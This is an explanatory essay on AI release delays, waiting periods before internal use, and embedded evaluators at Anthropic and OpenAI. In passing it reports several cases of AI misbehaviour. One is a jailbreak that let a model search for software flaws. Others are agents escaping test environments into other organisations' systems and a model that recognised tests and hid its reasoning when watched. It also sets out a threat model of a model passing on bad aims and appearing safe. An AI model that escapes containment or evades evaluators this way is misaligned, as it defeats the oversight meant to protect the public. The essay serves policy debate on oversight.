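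Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that let Fable search for software flaws. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave no more help than other public models did. It added that probably no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The Center for AI Safety replies that Anthropic itself considered the same model without safeguards too dangerous for general release. An independent measurement of how much the jailbreak let Fable do would settle the argument, but none is public.

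Anthropic then built a system to detect and block such attempts. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. Congress had passed no law requiring this approval.

An informal government request can be enough to limit a model's release. On 26 June, while Fable was still unavailable, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but the government had just taken a rival's product off the market for two weeks. OpenAI said it did not believe that such a process "should become the long-term default".

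Both developers objected to the lack of a predictable procedure more than to government involvement. OpenAI wanted a repeatable process for future releases, and Anthropic wanted a shared framework for judging how severe a jailbreak is. Their complaint is reasonable, since neither could have planned for a delay that ended only when officials were satisfied. A fixed period is easier to plan for, but it ends on schedule even if the tests have just revealed a serious fault. The last day of the period could also become the usual launch date, much as drug approvals clustered before the FDA's deadlines.

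### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

Both of these delays mainly kept customers from using a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would also limit developers' own use. He wants to limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better ones. Developers could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones for an initial 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, safety work would be exempt and the law would apply only to frontier companies.

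Anthropic has adopted a shorter version itself. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei may lengthen the wait later.

Anna Wang proposed a stricter rule in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), published 19 days before Amodei's proposal. A developer would first send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies the exact version of a model. Until the waiting period ended, staff could only test that version's safety. Because any change to the model would change the hash, the developer couldn't test one version and use another.

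| | Amodei's proposed law | Anthropic's own rule | Wang's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | 60 to 90 days at first | 14 days | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 |
| **Clock starts** | After training | After training | When the auditor receives the hash |
| **What has to wait** | Work on making future models more capable | The same | All internal use |
| **What can continue** | Safety work | Alignment, security and safety work | Safety tests and further training of the model |
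| **Who checks** | A government agency, with outside evaluators inside the company | Mainly Anthropic | The auditor |

It matters when the waiting period starts, because training often has no obvious end. A developer saves many versions of a model and may keep improving it for months. Wang's rule covers a whole model family as soon as one version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage. A standards body would later confirm or revoke the decision.

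Wang would let training continue during the wait. If training had to stop, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. With a 10-day wait, a company that submits a new version every day could use a new version every day after the first ten days, but each would be ten days old.

Wang's auditor would record when the wait began, but the developer would do the testing, so the rule guarantees a waiting period without guaranteeing that an outsider tests the model. The weakness of Anthropic's rule is that the company decides what counts as safety work. For instance, a tool that finds mistakes in training code could make the next model both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* compares Anthropic's rule to written instructions that nothing enforces.

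Tech Trenches makes the same complaint about Anthropic's decision to postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that some date moved. Anthropic says it used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

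### How much time the waits would gain

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would probably gain much less time. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay using a forecasting model made by the AI Futures Project. In the model, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrived about four months later with a 60-day wait and 37 days later with a 14-day wait. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

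Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives similar estimates for a wait of 60 to 90 days that starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement. Such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The estimated gain from Anthropic's six-week training delay is only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. The two analyses also aren't independent, because Lifland works at the AI Futures Project.

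A wait can be useful even if it hardly slows AI development. A 14-day wait would be longer than the 12 days Apollo had between receiving Claude Opus 4.6 and the model's public release, and it would come before the model had helped to build anything. But it would improve outside testing only if Anthropic gave outside testers its models at the start of the period, which the 14-day rule doesn't require.

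### If the model is already at work inside the company

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) rejected the assumption behind release rules, that a model is harmless until customers have it. Employees can misuse an unreleased model, the model itself can pursue aims its developer didn't intend, and thieves can steal it.

The incidents of 2026 support METR's point. AI agents escaped from closed test environments and reached other organisations' systems before outsiders had properly examined the safeguards around the agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) attributes the escapes to weak monitoring and containment inside the developers. A later launch date would not have prevented them. Wang's rule would have prevented only some, because testing continues during the wait and some of the agents escaped during tests.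 In those cases the developers needed more secure test environments.

The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and argues that delaying a release can itself be harmful.

1. A company uses a new model internally to develop a stronger one.
2. If the first model has bad aims, it can pass them on to the second.
3. By the time the second is ready for release, it may be good enough at appearing safe to pass the tests.
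4. Delaying releases leaves the first two steps untouched, while the public falls further behind what the company has.

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026, and the public still didn't have the model four months later. During such a gap, outside researchers can't study the most capable systems, and governments may not realise how fast those systems are improving. Giving selected partners access helps, but the AI Futures Project thinks it misses most of the benefits of a full release.

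The post also gives reasons to delay. Holding a model back keeps it from people who would use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons, at least for a while. It also keeps rivals from using the model in their own research or training on its output. A government that starts by delaying releases may later find it easier to restrict internal use. The AI Futures Project's conclusion is tentative and most convincing for dangers that begin inside the company. If the danger is a customer who wants to break into a hospital's computers, withholding the model addresses that danger directly, regardless of what the developer's staff do.

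In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes closing the gap between companies' internal and public models by letting companies use only publicly released models for their own research. From late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on an index of AI capabilities. Under Brinton's rule, a long delay before release would also hold up the developer's own research. That could lead a company to release a model early despite doubts about its safety, so the rule would also need strong release tests.

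### What waiting costs

During a delay, people go without the benefits of the new model but can still use the old one. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that businesses and researchers have barely begun to exploit existing models. A few weeks' delay is therefore a small loss for most users, but a larger one for someone who needs the new model to find security flaws before attackers do.

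Delay also helps competitors that don't have to wait. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei said Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. A law could end this disadvantage among American companies by making all of them wait. It would not bind Chinese developers, so Amodei wants it combined with tighter controls on chip exports. Lifland thinks the US would still need an agreement with China, because making AI very safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead.

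A company that withholds a model only from the public can keep using it for research, so developers have more reason to resist limits on internal use, even short ones, than limits on public release.

There may also be too few evaluators to use the extra time. Suppose a team can test only one model at a time, and two developers each submit a model on the same day under a rule that requires a 20-day wait. Both developers comply, but each model gets an average of ten days of the team's work. A rule set in calendar days therefore guarantees access to the model, but not 20 days of testing. A better rule might set a minimum amount of evaluators' working time, although developers would then have to wait their turn when several models were ready at once.

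Extra days of testing also help little if the tests don't work. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-6 Astra recognised many of Apollo's tests as tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

A rule that sets only a waiting period leaves open what happens after a bad result. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi notes that the major developers already test their models and doubts that mandatory tests and audits would have much effect. Amodei proposes letting the government use a defined procedure to block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects officials to have to make contested judgements, because nobody can yet measure these risks well.

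### Evaluators inside the company

A minimum testing period delays a launch less if the evaluators have started early. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with roughly the access of an employee, much like supervisors in some banks and inspectors in nuclear plants. They can learn how the company's systems work, look at versions of a model during training, and prepare their tests before the final version exists. A team already inside Anthropic might have had its experiments ready for Claude Opus 4.6, which Apollo declined to assess formally.

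Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe two early attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

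After the break-in, Amodei promised ongoing access for embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. The research group Transluce has six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack messages, and the company limits which employees they can talk to.

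OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said these terms make it easy for the company to hide things. They know the company well but have a dispute with it.

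#### Fixed or continuous assessment

A fixed assessment has a clear question and an end date. It needs fewer people, exposes fewer trade secrets and is easier to compare with later ones. But a company can prepare for it, and much can change between visits. Suppose evaluators spend three weeks at a company every six months. They are on site for about 12 per cent of the year, and if a dangerous change is made at a random time, about ten weeks pass on average before evaluators are next on site. Several new models may appear in that time.

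Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a separate investigation after any serious incident. Evaluators who stay can also check whether a fix still works after the next update. Where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible, the researchers would accept regular visits whose length can change with what the evaluators find.

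The main obstacle is again the shortage of qualified people. If five developers each hosted a team of Apollo's size for four months a year, the visits would occupy ten full-time evaluators. Continuous teams would take 30, and Apollo's assignment covers only one kind of risk. Evaluators who spend years beside the same colleagues may also become reluctant to criticise them. Rotating staff would reduce that danger, but each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems. A small permanent team, joined by specialists for major models, seems a sensible compromise while evaluators are scarce.

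Continuous access would also make waiting periods enforceable. An evaluator with the right logs could see when Anthropic finished training a model and whether anyone used it for prohibited research in the following 14 days. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. But none of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

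Being placed inside the company also doesn't give evaluators power over its launch dates. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to the government if nobody acts. The government would then need the legal power to stop a launch. Otherwise, it would have to improvise again, as it did with Fable.
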